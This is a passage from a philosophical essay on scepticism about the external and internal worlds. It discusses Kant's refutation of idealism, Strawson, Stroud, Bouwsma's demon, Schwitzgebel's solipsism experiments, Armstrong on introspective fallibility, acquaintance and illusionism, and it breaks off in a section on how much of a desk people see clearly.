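Vogel doubts that I always need the external world to date my experiences. Suppose I am comfortable now and remember being cold. I cannot be both at once, so I can infer from my own states alone that I was cold at some other time. But if I remember both being cold and being comfortable, I can infer only that these happened at different times, not which came first.

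Chignell describes people who could work out the whole order of their experiences from the inside. One hears a tone that rises slowly in pitch throughout his life, and another hears a quiet voice counting the seconds from his birth. They could date a headache by the tone's pitch or the voice's count. Guyer agrees that we might have had such inner clocks but says that we don't.

The philosopher Georges Dicker, who defends a version of Guyer's argument, agrees too. Chignell thinks this admission ruins the argument as a reading of Kant, who wanted to prove that there *must* be objects in space and could not have let his proof depend on an accident of human psychology. The admission does much less harm to the argument as a reply to the sceptic, who has no inner clock either. McDonough adds that our having any self-knowledge at all is also an accident.

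In *Kant's Refutation of Idealism*, a reply to Chignell, Dicker (2012) allows for a few exceptions. The British philosopher Jonathan Bennett described one rare kind, a memory that contains its own date. If I remember thinking about the first half of a football match while I watched the second, I know which half I saw first.

A worse problem for Dicker is that his version concerns only past experiences. Chignell points out that it could show at most that there *were* things outside me that I perceived and that caused those experiences. A demon who attacked me in middle age could have destroyed all those things last night.

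A demon could also attack memories. Gerken (2011), in his *Critical Notice of Brueckner's Essays on Skepticism*, discusses brains that a scientist puts into vats late in life. Such a brain would still have many true beliefs about its past, unless the scientist replaced its memories too. Gerken thinks a sceptic who adds this needs a further argument. Illusions show that false perceptions can seem just like true ones, but they don't show that anyone could replace a person's long-term memories wholesale. This demand may be fair when the sceptic's case involves scientists and brains, but a demon of the utmost power could replace those memories.

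Kant's argument starts from my knowledge of the order of my experiences, so it also assumes that I have had a series of them. Chignell observes that someone who thinks the world may be five minutes old, or that his memories may be in the wrong order, will not accept this starting point. Even Descartes's meditator might not accept it, because he doubts his memory, although in the Third Meditation he says he remembers having existed for some time.

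The argument depends much less on there being a single subject. The last of Kant's elastic balls would have memories that originated in other balls, and it would still need something like the sun to put those memories in order.

### From one consciousness to a world of objects

P. F. Strawson, the father of Galen Strawson, looked for an argument that did not depend on dating one's experiences. In *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), he argued that diverse experiences can belong to a single consciousness only if some of them are experiences of objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines his reasoning as follows:

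1. To be self-conscious, I must be able to think of various experiences as mine, and of myself as the one subject who has them.
2. To think of them as *my experiences*, I must be able to think of them as experiences.
3. To do that, I must be able to distinguish how things are from how I experience them.
4. Only experience of objects that do not depend on me makes room for this distinction.
5. So there are objects that do not depend on me.

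The third and most important step of the argument concerns an imaginary person whose whole experience consists of flashes of colour and bursts of sound. He never has reason to think that a flash was really red but looked orange, because there is nothing more to the flash than how it looks. Strawson thought that such a person could not form the idea of *an experience*, as opposed to what he experiences, and so could not think of himself as having a series of experiences.

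This does not yet rule out the demon, because his victim's experience is nothing like that. The victim seems to see a stick that looks bent in water but feels straight to the touch, so he concludes that it only looks bent. He distinguishes well between how things are and how they seem, even though there is no stick and no water. To do this, he needs experience that *seems* to be of objects.

The Canadian philosopher Barry Stroud made this into a general objection in 1968. Arguments like Strawson's, called *transcendental* arguments after Kant, start from something the sceptic accepts, such as that we have experiences, and are meant to show that it would be impossible unless something else were true. Stroud replied that the sceptic can always say that we need only *believe* the other thing, or that it need only seem true. To show that it is true, we would need a further principle, for example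 that a belief makes sense only if we can find out whether it is true. But this principle would refute the sceptic without Strawson's argument, since it already implies that we can find out whether there are objects.

Stroud's objection also threatens the fourth step of Kant's proof. The demon could give me experiences of a sun that rises and sets on time, and I could then use this imaginary sun to put my memories in the right order. A defender of Kant can reply that an imaginary sun does not last, because it exists only while I seem to see it, and that I could not know it was regular without already knowing the order of my experiences. I would certainly have to *believe* that the sun went on existing at night. But if the demon kept my experiences of it regular, it is hard to see why that belief would have to be true.

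Dicker's final version of the argument seems to reach the same result. To avoid assuming that memory is reliable, he starts only from the fact that I *seem* able to put my past experiences in order. Chignell replies that this could show at most that I *conceive* of some of my experiences as the effects of things outside me, which the sceptic need not deny.

Stern, in *Transcendental Arguments*, calls an argument *modest* if it sets out to show only how things must appear to us, or how we must believe them to be. A modest argument can still show that it is pointless to advise us to give up our belief in objects, if nobody could have a self-conscious life without it. But being unable to stop believing something is no evidence that it is true. De Sá Pereira (2022), in *Rejecting the Plea for Modesty*, offers a new reconstruction of Kant's Refutation that is meant to go further, establishing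 the truth about the world and answering Stroud.

Strawson assumes a single subject and a series of experiences, but not that the subject knows their order. He may not even need much of a series, because someone who sees a light and hears a noise at the same moment already has diverse experiences. If the sceptic does not grant a single subject, as with Thorpe's demon who destroys every self, the first step of the argument fails, leaving only the claim that *if* someone thinks of experiences as his own, he must also think of objects.

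### Bouwsma's flowers

In *Descartes' Evil Genius* (1949), the American philosopher O. K. Bouwsma told a story in which the demon does everything he can to deceive a young man called Tom. Bouwsma argued that Tom ends up with no false beliefs, but did not try to prove that there is no demon.

The demon first turns the whole world into paper. Tom is fooled at first, but he soon notices that the flowers and everything else are paper. The demon then destroys everything except Tom's mind, and gives Tom exactly the experiences he would have had anyway. Tom goes on enjoying his flowers and talking to his sweetheart, Milly. When the demon whispers that the flowers are an illusion, Tom is puzzled, because he knows what illusions are. Flowers in a mirror are an illusion because they look like flowers but he cannot touch or smell them, while the flowers in front of him pass every test he has.

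The demon can tell the difference only because he has a sense that Tom lacks. Bouwsma concluded that the demon was using the word "illusion" in his own way. When Tom calls something an illusion, he means that further experience could expose it, but no further experience could expose these flowers. By Tom's standards they are flowers, and the demon has failed to deceive him.

This works better for flowers than for Milly. Tom believes that she has thoughts and feelings of her own, and would be horrified to learn that she had none, even if he could never have found out. He would be wrong about her in a plain sense, whatever he could discover. If that is so, it is hard to see why his other beliefs should all be true merely because he could never find them false.

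Bouwsma's argument also requires Tom's life to go on. Tom can test a flower only by looking at it and then touching it, so he needs a series of experiences and a memory of what he is testing. Suppose that Tom came into existence a second ago, with a memory of picking the flowers, and will be gone in another second. He never picked any flowers, but he will have no further experiences that could expose the mistake.

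Schwitzgebel, in *The Weirdness of the World*, makes a similar point about computer simulations. Some philosophers hold that if we live in a simulation, we still know most of what we think we know, because cups and hands exist but are made of something unexpected. Schwitzgebel is somewhat sympathetic to this view if the simulation is large and stable. But if it runs for only two hours, or contains only one person in one room, most of its inhabitants' beliefs about the past and distant places would be false.

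### Testing solipsism

Schwitzgebel has also tried to find evidence for an external world by experiment. He set out to test *radical solipsism*, the view that nothing exists except his own stream of conscious experience, not even an unconscious part of his mind. Bertrand Russell had argued that this view leaves some experiences unexplained, such as the behaviour of a cat that seems to get hungry while nobody is looking at it. Schwitzgebel found the argument too sketchy, since cats can also seem hungry in dreams. He and Alan Moore, then his graduate student, looked for predictions on which solipsism and belief in an external world would differ.

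Schwitzgebel willed himself to draw the queen of clubs from a pack and drew another card. This showed that he could not control his experience, but a solipsist can explain that by saying that experiences follow laws of their own. He and Moore therefore tested a different prediction, that if solipsism were true, nothing in his experience should calculate better than he does, remember what he has forgotten, or outwit him.

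Schwitzgebel and Moore, in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, describe three experiments they carried out in one day. In the first, a spreadsheet generated twenty four-digit numbers that were not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Schwitzgebel took about two seconds to guess whether each was prime, had the spreadsheet test them, and then worked out the answers by hand. He did this once with ordinary numerals and once with Roman ones.

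In the second experiment, Moore read out twenty three-digit numbers twice. Schwitzgebel recalled as many as he could, then tried to pick them out from a list of forty. He did the same with twenty groups of three letters, after a two-minute delay. Moore then showed him what he said were the original lists and explained the rules he had used to make them. The numbers were the decimal digits of 1 divided by 2012, and the letters were every other letter from a famous passage of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech.

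In the third experiment, they played twenty games of speed chess, with about five seconds for each move.

| Test | Schwitzgebel | What he compared himself with |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or not, ordinary numerals | 11 of 20 right | Spreadsheet: 19 of 20 |
| Prime or not, Roman numerals | 13 of 20 right | Spreadsheet: 19 of 20 |
| Three-digit numbers | 7 of 20 recalled, 14 recognised | Moore's list: all 20 fitted his rule |
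| Groups of three letters | 8 of 20 recalled, 18 recognised | Moore's list: all 20 fitted his rule |
| Speed chess | 2 wins, 1 stalemate | Moore: 17 wins |

The spreadsheet may have done even better than its scores suggest, because Schwitzgebel later found that he had made a mistake in checking each set of numbers. If there were no real difference in accuracy, gaps at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time for the ordinary numerals and 4.4% of the time for the Roman ones.

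The memory test depends on an inference, because Schwitzgebel could not directly compare Moore's second list with the items he had forgotten. But the items he remembered all fitted Moore's rules. He and Moore put the chance of finding some simple rule that fitted them by accident at about one in a million. He therefore concluded that the same rules had produced the original lists, and that something outside his stream of experience had preserved the forgotten items.

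A solipsist could say that laws link these experiences directly to one another. In the first experiment, such a law would have to make the word "prime" appear next to "1867" and "3023" but not next to similar-looking numerals, and it would have to work for Roman numerals too. The right numerals share a mathematical property that Schwitzgebel had not yet recognised. A law like that is possible, but it would be strange in a universe that contains only his experiences.

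The experiments are not evidence against the demon, who exists outside Schwitzgebel's mind and could presumably beat him at chess. Schwitzgebel says his results fit an external world consisting of an evil demon or an unconscious part of his own mind. The chess result also does not help Moore, the winner, show that Schwitzgebel exists. Moore added a note agreeing that Schwitzgebel was right about Moore's existence, but saying that he could not yet affirm Schwitzgebel's, because he himself seemed to be a sort of chess-playing god.

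Schwitzgebel and Moore say they rely on ordinary scientific reasoning, Schwitzgebel's introspective knowledge of his experience, and his memories from the start of the experiments onwards, but not on any memory of the day before. They explicitly set aside the possibility that the world began two seconds ago. So they need a series of experiences that lasts a few hours, and they need to know its order, since a guess made after seeing the answer would be worthless. They do not need a single subject, because solipsism as they define it concerns a stream of experience, not who owns it.

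If the sceptic does not grant that the series of chess games took place, Schwitzgebel has only a present impression of having lost many times. He might try to explain that impression by appealing to a world outside him, but he could no longer claim to have done an experiment.

### Is it fair to assume a past?

A reply begs the question if it assumes something that the sceptic it answers has called into doubt. The external-world sceptic usually leaves "I and my thoughts" undoubted, and so grants both a series of experiences and a subject who has them. He does not explicitly grant that I *know* their order. But the sceptic Kant had in mind holds that we know the mind well and the world not at all, so he cannot object when Kant asks how we know even the order of our own thoughts.

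These philosophers are therefore entitled to assume a past when they argue with that sceptic. They still do not refute him, mostly for reasons unrelated to memory. Stroud's objection works even if my memory is perfect, because the demon could give me a long, orderly life of experiences that only seem to be of objects. Descartes's test is the exception, because it relies on my really having connected the present with my past, and Hobbes doubted whether I have.

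The sceptic can also take back his concession that I have a past. He grants it because it makes the scenario easy to imagine, and both premises of his argument remain the same without it. To argue that I do not know I have hands, he only has to ask what reason I can give *now* for thinking that there is no demon.

A sceptic who takes back the concession, and so no longer claims to know his past, weakens his position. He cannot appeal to earlier illusions and dreams, as Descartes did, and must rely on the mere possibility of error. He also cannot say that he knows his own mental life and is ignorant only of the external world, because nearly all of that life is in the past.

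He can still say he knows how things seem to him now. None of these replies questions that, and most depend on it. Schwitzgebel assumed he was right about what he seemed to see on the screen. If he could be wrong about whether he seemed to see the word "prime", he could also be wrong about the spreadsheet's score.

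## Whether the demon could deceive us about our own experience

Philosophers disagree about whether Descartes's demon could make us wrong about our present experience. A sceptic who stops claiming to know his past can still say how things seem to him now, but the demon can interfere with his judgement as well as his senses.

### Why the demon seems powerless here

Suppose the demon wants to deceive me about whether I am experiencing red. He can easily deceive me about tomatoes by making me seem to see one when there is none. But if he makes it seem to me that I see red, he has given me an experience of red, and my belief that I am having one is true.

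Fool's gold can look like gold without being gold, because it lacks gold's chemical makeup. But on this view, an experience of red is nothing more than what it is like for me to have it, so anything that is exactly like that for me is an experience of red. Likewise, if the demon gave me a perfect imitation of a toothache, it would hurt just as much as a real one, and so it would be real pain.

Schwarz supports this view with the example of an ordinary skiing trip. You see the snow-covered slopes and feel the icy wind in your face, and no demon is involved. Schwarz says the probability that you are in that situation now is arguably zero, because your present experience is nothing like that. It seems you can rule out any situation in which your experience would be different enough from what it is now. He thinks this is why sceptical scenarios almost always leave our experiences alone and change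 only the rest of the world.

Most people would share the confidence about our own experience that Schwarz's example shows. But the reader in his example judges her experience correctly. To deceive her about it, the demon would have to make her judge it incorrectly.

### Armstrong's argument

In 1962 the philosopher Kurt Baier argued that if materialism is true, people could be wrong even about whether they are in pain. Many philosophers at the time thought such mistakes impossible, so this looked like a serious objection to materialism. David Armstrong, an Australian materialist, accepted that people could be wrong about their own pain and defended that view.

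In a paper of 1963, Armstrong asked whether introspective knowledge is "incorrigible". By this, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he meant infallible. His main argument, applied to red, runs:

1. My judgement that I am experiencing red is distinct from the experience.
2. If two things are distinct, either could exist without the other.
3. So I could judge that I am experiencing red when I am not.

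Armstrong took the second premise from Hume, who used it to argue that no cause guarantees its effect. "Distinct" has to mean that the two things have no part in common, because a pair of shoes is not the same thing as the left shoe, but the pair could not exist without it.

The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that a husband is distinct from his wife, yet nobody can be a husband without having a wife. Armstrong's defenders can answer that the man could have existed even if his wife had never been born, though he would not have been a husband.

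This answer works for husbands but creates a difficulty about pain. Armstrong defined mental states by what typically causes them and what they typically cause. If causing the belief that one is in pain is part of what makes a state a pain, a state without that effect would not be a pain, just as a man without a wife is not a husband. A defender of the argument can avoid this difficulty by saying that "pain" names a certain feeling, whatever that feeling causes. This departs from Armstrong's theory but is closer to what most people mean by the word.

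It seems that my experience of red normally causes me to judge that I am having it. The demon already produces the sight of a tomato without the tomato that would normally cause it. If he can also produce the judgement without the experience, he can deceive me about my own mind. This argument does not require a principle about all distinct things.

### The dreamer and the neurosurgeon

When Schwitzgebel looks at a bright red object in good light, he can hardly imagine being wrong that he is having an experience of red. But he can hardly imagine being wrong about the chair he is sitting in either. Philosophers manage to doubt the chair by supposing that they are dreaming or that someone is manipulating their brains, and he thinks both suppositions also cast doubt on the experience of red.

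People make absurd judgements in dreams. Schwitzgebel has mistaken a seal for his sister without noticing anything odd, and has thought he could stick out his tongue without it coming out. If I might be dreaming now, my judgement that I am having a reddish experience might be similarly delirious, with nothing reddish in my experience. He even finds it "not entirely preposterous" that we have no colour experiences when we sleep, and that we invent all our judgements about the colours in our dreams.

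In Schwitzgebel's second case, malevolent neurosurgeons from Alpha Centauri control my brain. If they can give me false experiences, he sees no reason why they could not suppress a reddish experience and directly produce the judgement that I am having one.

The neurosurgeons' victim is awake, so their case avoids the objection that a dreamer only imagines judging that the seal is his sister. The neurosurgeons could also make their victim judge "I am looking at the red right now, not merely judging that I experience it," so I cannot rule out deception by saying the same about myself.

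Unlike the usual demon, Schwitzgebel's demon has to change a person's inner states to make her true beliefs false. Silins points out in *The Evil Demon Inside* that we cannot keep those states fixed while varying whether her beliefs about them are true. If I correctly believe that I am experiencing red, the demon can make that belief false only by removing my experience of red.

This weakens the sceptic's position. When he argued that I do not know I have hands, he could say that my experience would be the same if a demon were deceiving me. Now he can say only that my *judgements* would be the same. If my evidence for thinking that I experience red is the experience itself, I have evidence that the victim lacks, much as Leite's sober man has evidence about his speech that the drunk man lacks. But if my evidence is only that I am strongly inclined to judge that I experience red, the victim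 and I have the same evidence.

Schwitzgebel concludes that neither kind of judgement is absolutely secure. He thinks that, if we set demons and dreams aside, "I am having a red experience" and "there is paper in my hands" are both as secure as anyone could reasonably want. His two cases do not show that we are *often* wrong about our experience, and he relies on other evidence for that claim.

### Two meanings of "seems"

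If the neurosurgeons could succeed, there must be something wrong with the argument that the demon defeats himself by making it seem to me that I see red. That argument has two premises:

1. If the demon deceives me into thinking that I am experiencing red, he makes it seem to me that I see red.
2. If it seems to me that I see red, I am having an experience of red.

As Schwitzgebel's example of the Democrats' prospects illustrated, "it seems to me" can express a cautious opinion or describe an experience. The first premise is true if "seems" expresses an opinion, because the demon only has to give me a belief. The second is true if "seems" describes my experience, but then it means only that if I am having an experience of red, I am having one. For the argument to work, "seems" must have the same meaning in both premises, and then the argument leaves one of them unsupported.

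It can also sound redundant to say that it *appears* to me that something *appears* red. Schwitzgebel replies that if the first "appears" expresses an opinion and the second describes an experience, the sentence means that I am inclined to think I am having a certain experience, and what I am inclined to think can be wrong.

He gives the example of a cross whose two lines are equally long. Someone tells you that one may look longer, and you try to decide whether it does. You may be unsure, or change your mind. You might miss an illusion that is in your experience, or report one that isn't because a theory led you to expect it. You know the lines are equally long, so your uncertainty is about how they look.

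A defender of Descartes can point out that a slight difference between two lines is much harder to judge than a bright patch of red. This may explain why the cross puzzles people and the red does not, but it shows only that the judgement about red is easier, not that it could not be false. To show that, the defender has to connect the judgement with the experience more closely than a cause is connected with its effect.

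### Shoemaker on self-blindness

*Introspection and Distinctness* contrasts Armstrong's theory that introspection is a kind of self-scanning with Sydney Shoemaker's view that introspective beliefs are not distinct from the states they are about. It describes Shoemaker as one of Armstrong's most ardent critics.

Shoemaker argued that no one could be "self-blind". A self-blind woman would be rational and know what pain is, but she could learn that she was in pain only in the way other people could, for instance by noticing that she was limping. Shoemaker reasoned that someone in pain wants it to stop, and if she is rational, she takes a painkiller and tells the doctor where it hurts. A woman who did all this for good reasons would already believe that she was in pain. He concluded that for a rational person with the right concepts, believing that one is in pain is part of being in pain.

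If Shoemaker is right, a rational person cannot be in pain without being able to tell. But the demon needs the opposite case, in which someone believes she is in pain and isn't. A smile is not wholly distinct from a face, since it cannot exist without one, but a face can exist without a smile. Similarly, Shoemaker might rule out pain without the belief and still leave room for the belief without pain. His argument also applies only to rational people, and a demon who can make me miscount the sides of a square can make me irrational.

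Schwitzgebel says his argument requires only that the judgement could occur without the experience, not that the two be entirely distinct. He sees no reason to deny this possibility except a prior commitment to infallibility. That is a little unfair to Shoemaker, who had a theory of what mental states are. But Shoemaker's argument about self-blindness does not rule out Schwitzgebel's neurosurgeon scenario.

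Silins counts Shoemaker among the *constitutivists*, who hold that an introspective belief is justified at least partly by the mental state it is about. On this view, a justified introspective belief cannot be false, because without the state it would not be justified. Silins rejects this. He imagines a man called René who sincerely judges something, for instance that it is raining. Meanwhile, a demon briefly erases so many of René's tendencies to act and plan accordingly that he no longer counts as believing it. René wrongly concludes that he believes it is raining.

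Silins thinks René is still justified. It would be irrational for him to judge "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is", and his conscious judgement that it is raining gives him a reason to say he believes it. Belief may be a special case, because it depends on much that does not pass through consciousness, whereas a toothache does not seem to. But if introspective beliefs can be justified even when they are false, we can have good reason to trust them without being infallible.

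### Experience that presents itself

When people first hear about the demon, they find it fairly easy to doubt the external world, but doubting that they are in pain seems absurd. Graham, Horgan and Tienson (2006) explain this in *Internal-world skepticism and mental self-presentation* by saying that experience is *self-presenting*. On their view, a person in pain is aware of it simply by having it, without a separate step of detection that the demon could interfere with.

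Horgan sums up the idea by saying that with conscious experience, "the appearance just is the reality". This explains well why the demon cannot give me a pain that only seems to hurt. It also resembles the view of Descartes's followers that a thought and the awareness of it are the same thing.

But it leaves open whether the demon can give me a false *belief* that I am in pain. Horgan himself accepts this. He thinks an experience cannot differ from how it feels, but can differ from what the person having it is inclined to believe about it. Schwitzgebel goes further and thinks people's mistakes about their experience count against any strong version of self-presentation.

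### Acquaintance

Some philosophers try to close the remaining gap between an experience and our judgement about it by making the experience part of the judgement. They rely on *acquaintance*, a supposed direct awareness in which the experience itself, rather than a representation of it, is present to the mind. Bertrand Russell introduced the modern use of the term and thought we were acquainted only with things whose existence we could not doubt.

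Gertler (2012), in *Renewed Acquaintance*, defends a more modest version, on which *some* introspective judgements meet three conditions. They are tied to the experience more directly than by a causal link, their justification depends only on the person's conscious states at the time, and they are better justified than any judgement about the world that doesn't meet the first two conditions.

Gertler invites her readers to pinch themselves gently and attend to the sensation. I might then judge that *this* quality is present in my experience now. The word "this" refers to the quality I am attending to, much as "that man" can refer to someone I am pointing at. But I see the man because light from him reaches my eyes and causes an experience. With the pinch, she argues, no causal chain comes between me and the quality. The way things seem to me consists in my having that sensation, and the sensation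 directly supplies what my judgement is about.

Gertler agrees with most of what Schwitzgebel says about the two senses of "seems". She accepts that judgements express what we are inclined to believe, and that this can differ from what we experience. In her example, a hen has 48 speckles on the side facing me, and I might be inclined to think that my experience is of 47 speckles when it is of 48. She also accepts that the student with the icicle at his throat expected pain and so wrongly judged that he was in pain. She denies only that the two senses always differ. In the best cases, what I am inclined to believe about an experience consists in how it feels.

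She recommends extreme caution in reaching such a case. I set aside everything I expect or know about the sensation, such as that my fingers caused it and that other people would call it a pinch, until I am inclined to believe only what the sensation itself supports. She finds it nearly impossible to doubt what remains. If I have good reason to suspect that an evil genius is causing my experience of a table, I am no longer justified in believing that the table is there. But I would still be justified in believing that I feel the pinching sensation, even though an evil genius might be causing it too.

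The philosopher David Chalmers argued in a similar way for a restricted form of infallibility. He held that when someone attends to a quality of her experience, she can form what he called a *direct phenomenal concept*, which is based entirely on that attention and includes the quality itself. If she then judges that her present experience has *that* quality, she cannot be wrong, because without the quality she would lack the concept needed for the judgement.

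Schwitzgebel doubts that so restricted a claim has much useful content, and it does leave out a good deal. "This quality is present" does not establish that the quality is red, or that it is the same as the one I had a minute ago. To judge that, I have to compare it with other experiences, and the demon can interfere with my memory of them. The judgement is also hard to share. If I told a dentist only that I had *this*, he would not know whether I needed treatment.

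A demon could also give me a judgement that only resembles one of these. I would think "this quality is present" while attending to nothing, so "this" would refer to nothing. Thorpe raised the same difficulty about the thought "this bottle is blue". Chalmers and Gertler can reply that when I do attend to a pinch, my judgement is true and the pinch justifies it, even if a demon has deceived someone else in this way.

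This is a good reply to a sceptic who says that I do not *know* what I am experiencing. It is less helpful to Descartes, who wanted a belief that he could find no reason to doubt. If the victim is just as sure as I am, my being sure does not rule out that I am the victim.

### Scepticism about the internal world

Gertler assumes that when I pinch myself, I can turn my attention to the sensation. Alex Byrne doubts that we learn about our own minds this way. In *Skepticism about the Internal World*, he argues that knowledge of our minds is harder to defend against a sceptic than knowledge of the external world.

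Suppose you are looking at a cat asleep on a mat, and someone asks whether you see a cat. You answer by looking at the cat. Byrne contrasts this with reading about a baseball game in a newspaper, where you can turn your attention from the game to the page and notice that the story is in two columns. You cannot turn your attention from the cat to your *seeing* of the cat in the same way, because when you open your eyes you find only the cat and its surroundings.

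If that is right, your evidence that you see the cat consists of facts about the cat, for example that it is black and furry and a few feet in front of you. Byrne then introduces the *mindless hypothesis*. You look and behave like anyone else, but you have no mind at all, and you see, feel and believe nothing. The cat would still be black and furry, and still a few feet away. The argument runs:

1. If you know that you see a cat, you know it only from evidence about your surroundings.
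2. That evidence does not favour your seeing the cat over the mindless hypothesis.
3. So you do not know that you see a cat.

A natural objection is that you can't be mindless because it *seems* to you that you see a cat. Byrne replies that if the hypothesis were true, nothing would seem to you to be the case. Another objection is that the sceptic has admitted you know something about the cat, and only something with a mind can know anything. Byrne agrees that this makes the hypothesis false. But the sceptic claims only that you do not *know* it is false, and you do not learn from facts about the cat that you know them.

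Byrne thinks that people know a great deal about their own minds, and he presents the argument to show that it is unclear how. His first premise is the most open to question, because it is plausible for seeing a cat but much less so for pain. Byrne says that you find out whether you feel a twinge in your elbow by examining your elbow. But people who have lost an arm can feel pain where the elbow used to be, even though they have no elbow to examine. Gertler would say that they attend to the pain.

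The mindless hypothesis is also too extreme to threaten someone who is thinking about it. "I am thinking" is a self-verifying thought, and a mindless body could not think it. A less extreme hypothesis avoids this problem. On that hypothesis, I think and make judgements, including the judgement that my experiences have a special felt quality, but nothing in me has any such quality.

### Illusionism

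*Illusionists* believe that something like this is true of all of us. They hold that experience does not have the special felt qualities that introspection attributes to it. Keith Frankish, a British philosopher, gave the view its present name in 2016.

Frankish accepts that we have experiences such as toothaches. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts him with philosophers such as Paul and Patricia Churchland, who deny that the mental states in question exist at all. Frankish says that experiences have *quasi-phenomenal* properties, which consist in what a state does in the mind, such as making us wince or hold our jaw. Introspection misrepresents these properties as a private, indescribable feel, much as someone might mistake the effect of real sunlight and raindrops for a coloured arch standing in a field.

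Illusionists are mainly trying to solve what Chalmers called the *hard problem*. Beghetto (2024), in *The Realist Dilemma*, states it as the question of whether there is a physicalist explanation of why there is something it is like to see or feel. If there isn't something it is like to see or feel, the problem disappears. Scientists would then have to explain only why we are so convinced that there is, which may be difficult but is an ordinary question about how brains form judgements.

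Many people find this incredible, and Galen Strawson has called it the silliest claim ever made. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, defends it by arguing against *realism*, the view that the felt qualities exist. He divides consciousness, as realists understand it, into an experience and the subject's awareness of what the experience is like. He distinguishes four ways a realist might picture it, and argues that realism is incoherent.

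Illusionists think our situation is much like that of the neurosurgeons' victim, although nobody is deliberately deceiving us. The neurosurgeons suppress his experience of red but leave him judging that he has one. According to illusionists, introspection makes everyone judge that their experiences have felt qualities, although no experiences do. Armstrong's argument supports this possibility, because if a judgement about a felt quality could not occur without that quality, our conviction that we have felt qualities would prove that we do.

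Illusionism does not follow from Armstrong's argument, however, because the argument shows only that beliefs about our own experience could be false. Illusionists need a further reason to think that they are false, and they usually cite the failure of other attempts to explain how felt qualities fit into the physical world.

### Could a brain be infallible about itself?

The writer Rob Bensinger argues that certainty about felt qualities does not fit with what we know about brains. He has been an illusionist for more than ten years and says he still has a strong impression that he could not be wrong about his own experience. He asks how a brain could be built to make this impression correct.

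My brain can know how loud the refrigerator is because the refrigerator shakes the air, the air moves my eardrums, and my ears send signals to my brain. One part of my brain could keep track of another part in a similar way. But signals can go wrong, and the brain could transmit knowledge infallibly from one group of nerve cells to another only if nothing, not even a stray gamma ray, could alter the message. When I say or write that I am certain I see red, I also rely on a chain of such signals to my mouth or hand.

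A defender of infallibility could reply that only some small part of the brain has the certainty, for an instant, and cannot pass it on to my speech, my memory or even my mind a millisecond later. Bensinger then asks for a diagram showing how anyone could design even that part to have infallible access to its own state and to know that it was infallible. He allows that a system might never in practice make a particular kind of mistake, but says it could not be completely certain of this, because its designers might have made an error.

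Gertler's answer to the first part of this argument is that the sensation is part of the judgement, so the judgement contains no signal that could go wrong. She could accept that this does not help with what I later say or remember. But she still has to explain how including the sensation gives me *knowledge* of it. A coin that has landed heads up cannot fail to be heads up, but it does not know anything. Gertler says that attention makes the difference, and Bensinger would ask what attention is in the brain and whether it could fail.

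A dualist, who thinks as Descartes did that the mind is not physical, can turn the argument around. If no physical thing could be infallible about its own pain, and I am infallible about mine, then I am not a physical thing. But this argument depends on the premise that I am infallible about my pain, and Schwitzgebel's case of the neurosurgeons casts doubt on that premise.

Bensinger also argues from evolution. Our ancestors benefited from noticing that they were hungry, or that a smell was like one that had made them ill. They could do this by keeping track of what their mental states did. If felt qualities don't affect what we do, being right about them never helped anyone survive, so we should not expect introspection to be accurate on this point. This is a reasonable argument against a realist who thinks that felt qualities have no effects, but one who thinks that we pull our hands out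 of the fire because it hurts will reject the premise.

### The realist's answer

Chalmers objected in 2018 that illusionists, who deny that felt experience exists, cannot describe the illusion without reintroducing such experience. He argued that having the impression of being in pain already feels like something, so an illusion of pain would itself be painful.

This objection resembles the argument that the demon defeats himself, and the word "seems" raises the same problem in both. When illusionists say that felt qualities only seem to exist, they mean that introspection leads us to *judge* that they exist. If a judgement can occur without the quality it is about, the illusion does not have to be felt. The objection therefore works only if the realist has some other reason to think the impression is more than a judgement.

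Realists usually say the reason is obvious. Chalmers argues, in the style of Moore's proof, that people sometimes feel pain, that nobody ever does if illusionism is true, and that illusionism is therefore false. He does not deny that illusionism is coherent or that there are strong arguments for it, but he thinks we have more reason to believe that people feel pain than to accept any of those arguments.

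In *How can you be so sure?*, Kammerer (2021) replies that defenders of this argument cannot adequately support its main premise without begging the question. The illusionist agrees that people feel pain in the everyday sense of having states that make them groan and look for aspirin. The premise refutes him only if "pain" means a state with the special felt quality. The natural way to support the premise in that sense is to appeal to introspection, but the illusionist claims that introspection misleads us on this point. Wright's observer made a similar mistake when he used the town hall clock to check its own accuracy.

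*Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* (2024) notes that Chalmers argued in 2022 that Moore's original proof was wrong. The paper defends Moore's proof and concludes that Chalmers's version cannot refute illusionism. Chalmers could consistently reject Moore's proof and accept his own if he thinks we know our pains directly and our hands only through experience. But he would then be relying on something like acquaintance, which illusionists also reject.

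Kammerer seems to be right that the argument should not persuade an illusionist. But a realist might want only to know what he should believe himself, and he may use all his evidence to decide. If he is acquainted with his pain, that acquaintance gives him a reason to reject illusionism, even if he can't use it to convince Kammerer. The illusionist will answer that a person under the illusion would reason in the same way. As with the neurosurgeons, they disagree about whether a person's evidence is the experience or only a judgement about it.

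A realist also does not need to claim infallibility. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* lists several kinds of realist, including physicalists who think experience depends on the brain and dualists who think it is fundamental. A physicalist can accept Armstrong's argument and admit that a powerful enough demon could make him wrong about his own pain. He can add that he has no more reason to believe in such a demon than in one who has destroyed his hands. Bensinger does not object to someone being highly confident that his experiences are real, as long as enough evidence could change his mind.

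An illusionist has to weigh the difficulty of fitting felt qualities into physics against how obvious it is that a toothache hurts. Experience has proved very hard to explain, but scientists have often failed for a long time to explain things that turned out to be real. Denying that toothaches have any felt quality would require a much stronger argument than the failure of present theories to explain experience.

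Even if illusionists are right, having a toothache still differs from not having one. Frankish's quasi-phenomenal properties are present in a patient with a toothache and absent in a child who is pretending to have one. The patient may be wrong about the ultimate nature of his ache, but he can still be right that he has one, that it is getting worse, and that it is on the left side.

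## Evidence of error about our own experience

The case of the neurosurgeons shows at most that someone *could* be wrong about an experience of red. Schwitzgebel also claims, much more boldly, that most of us make large and lasting mistakes about basic features of our own experience, even when we are calm, pay attention and take our time. He means mistakes about what it is like to look at a desk, to be angry, or to think about the Prince of Wales, rather than about our character or hidden motives, where most people already accept that they can be wrong.

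### How much do you see clearly?

When Schwitzgebel asks people looking at a desk how much of it they see clearly at once, most say a fairly wide area, perhaps a square foot, with its shapes, colours and textures all sharp. But the eye picks out fine detail only in a central region of one to two degrees, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. On a desk two feet away, two degrees covers a circle less than an inch across, which is less than 1/250 of a square foot.

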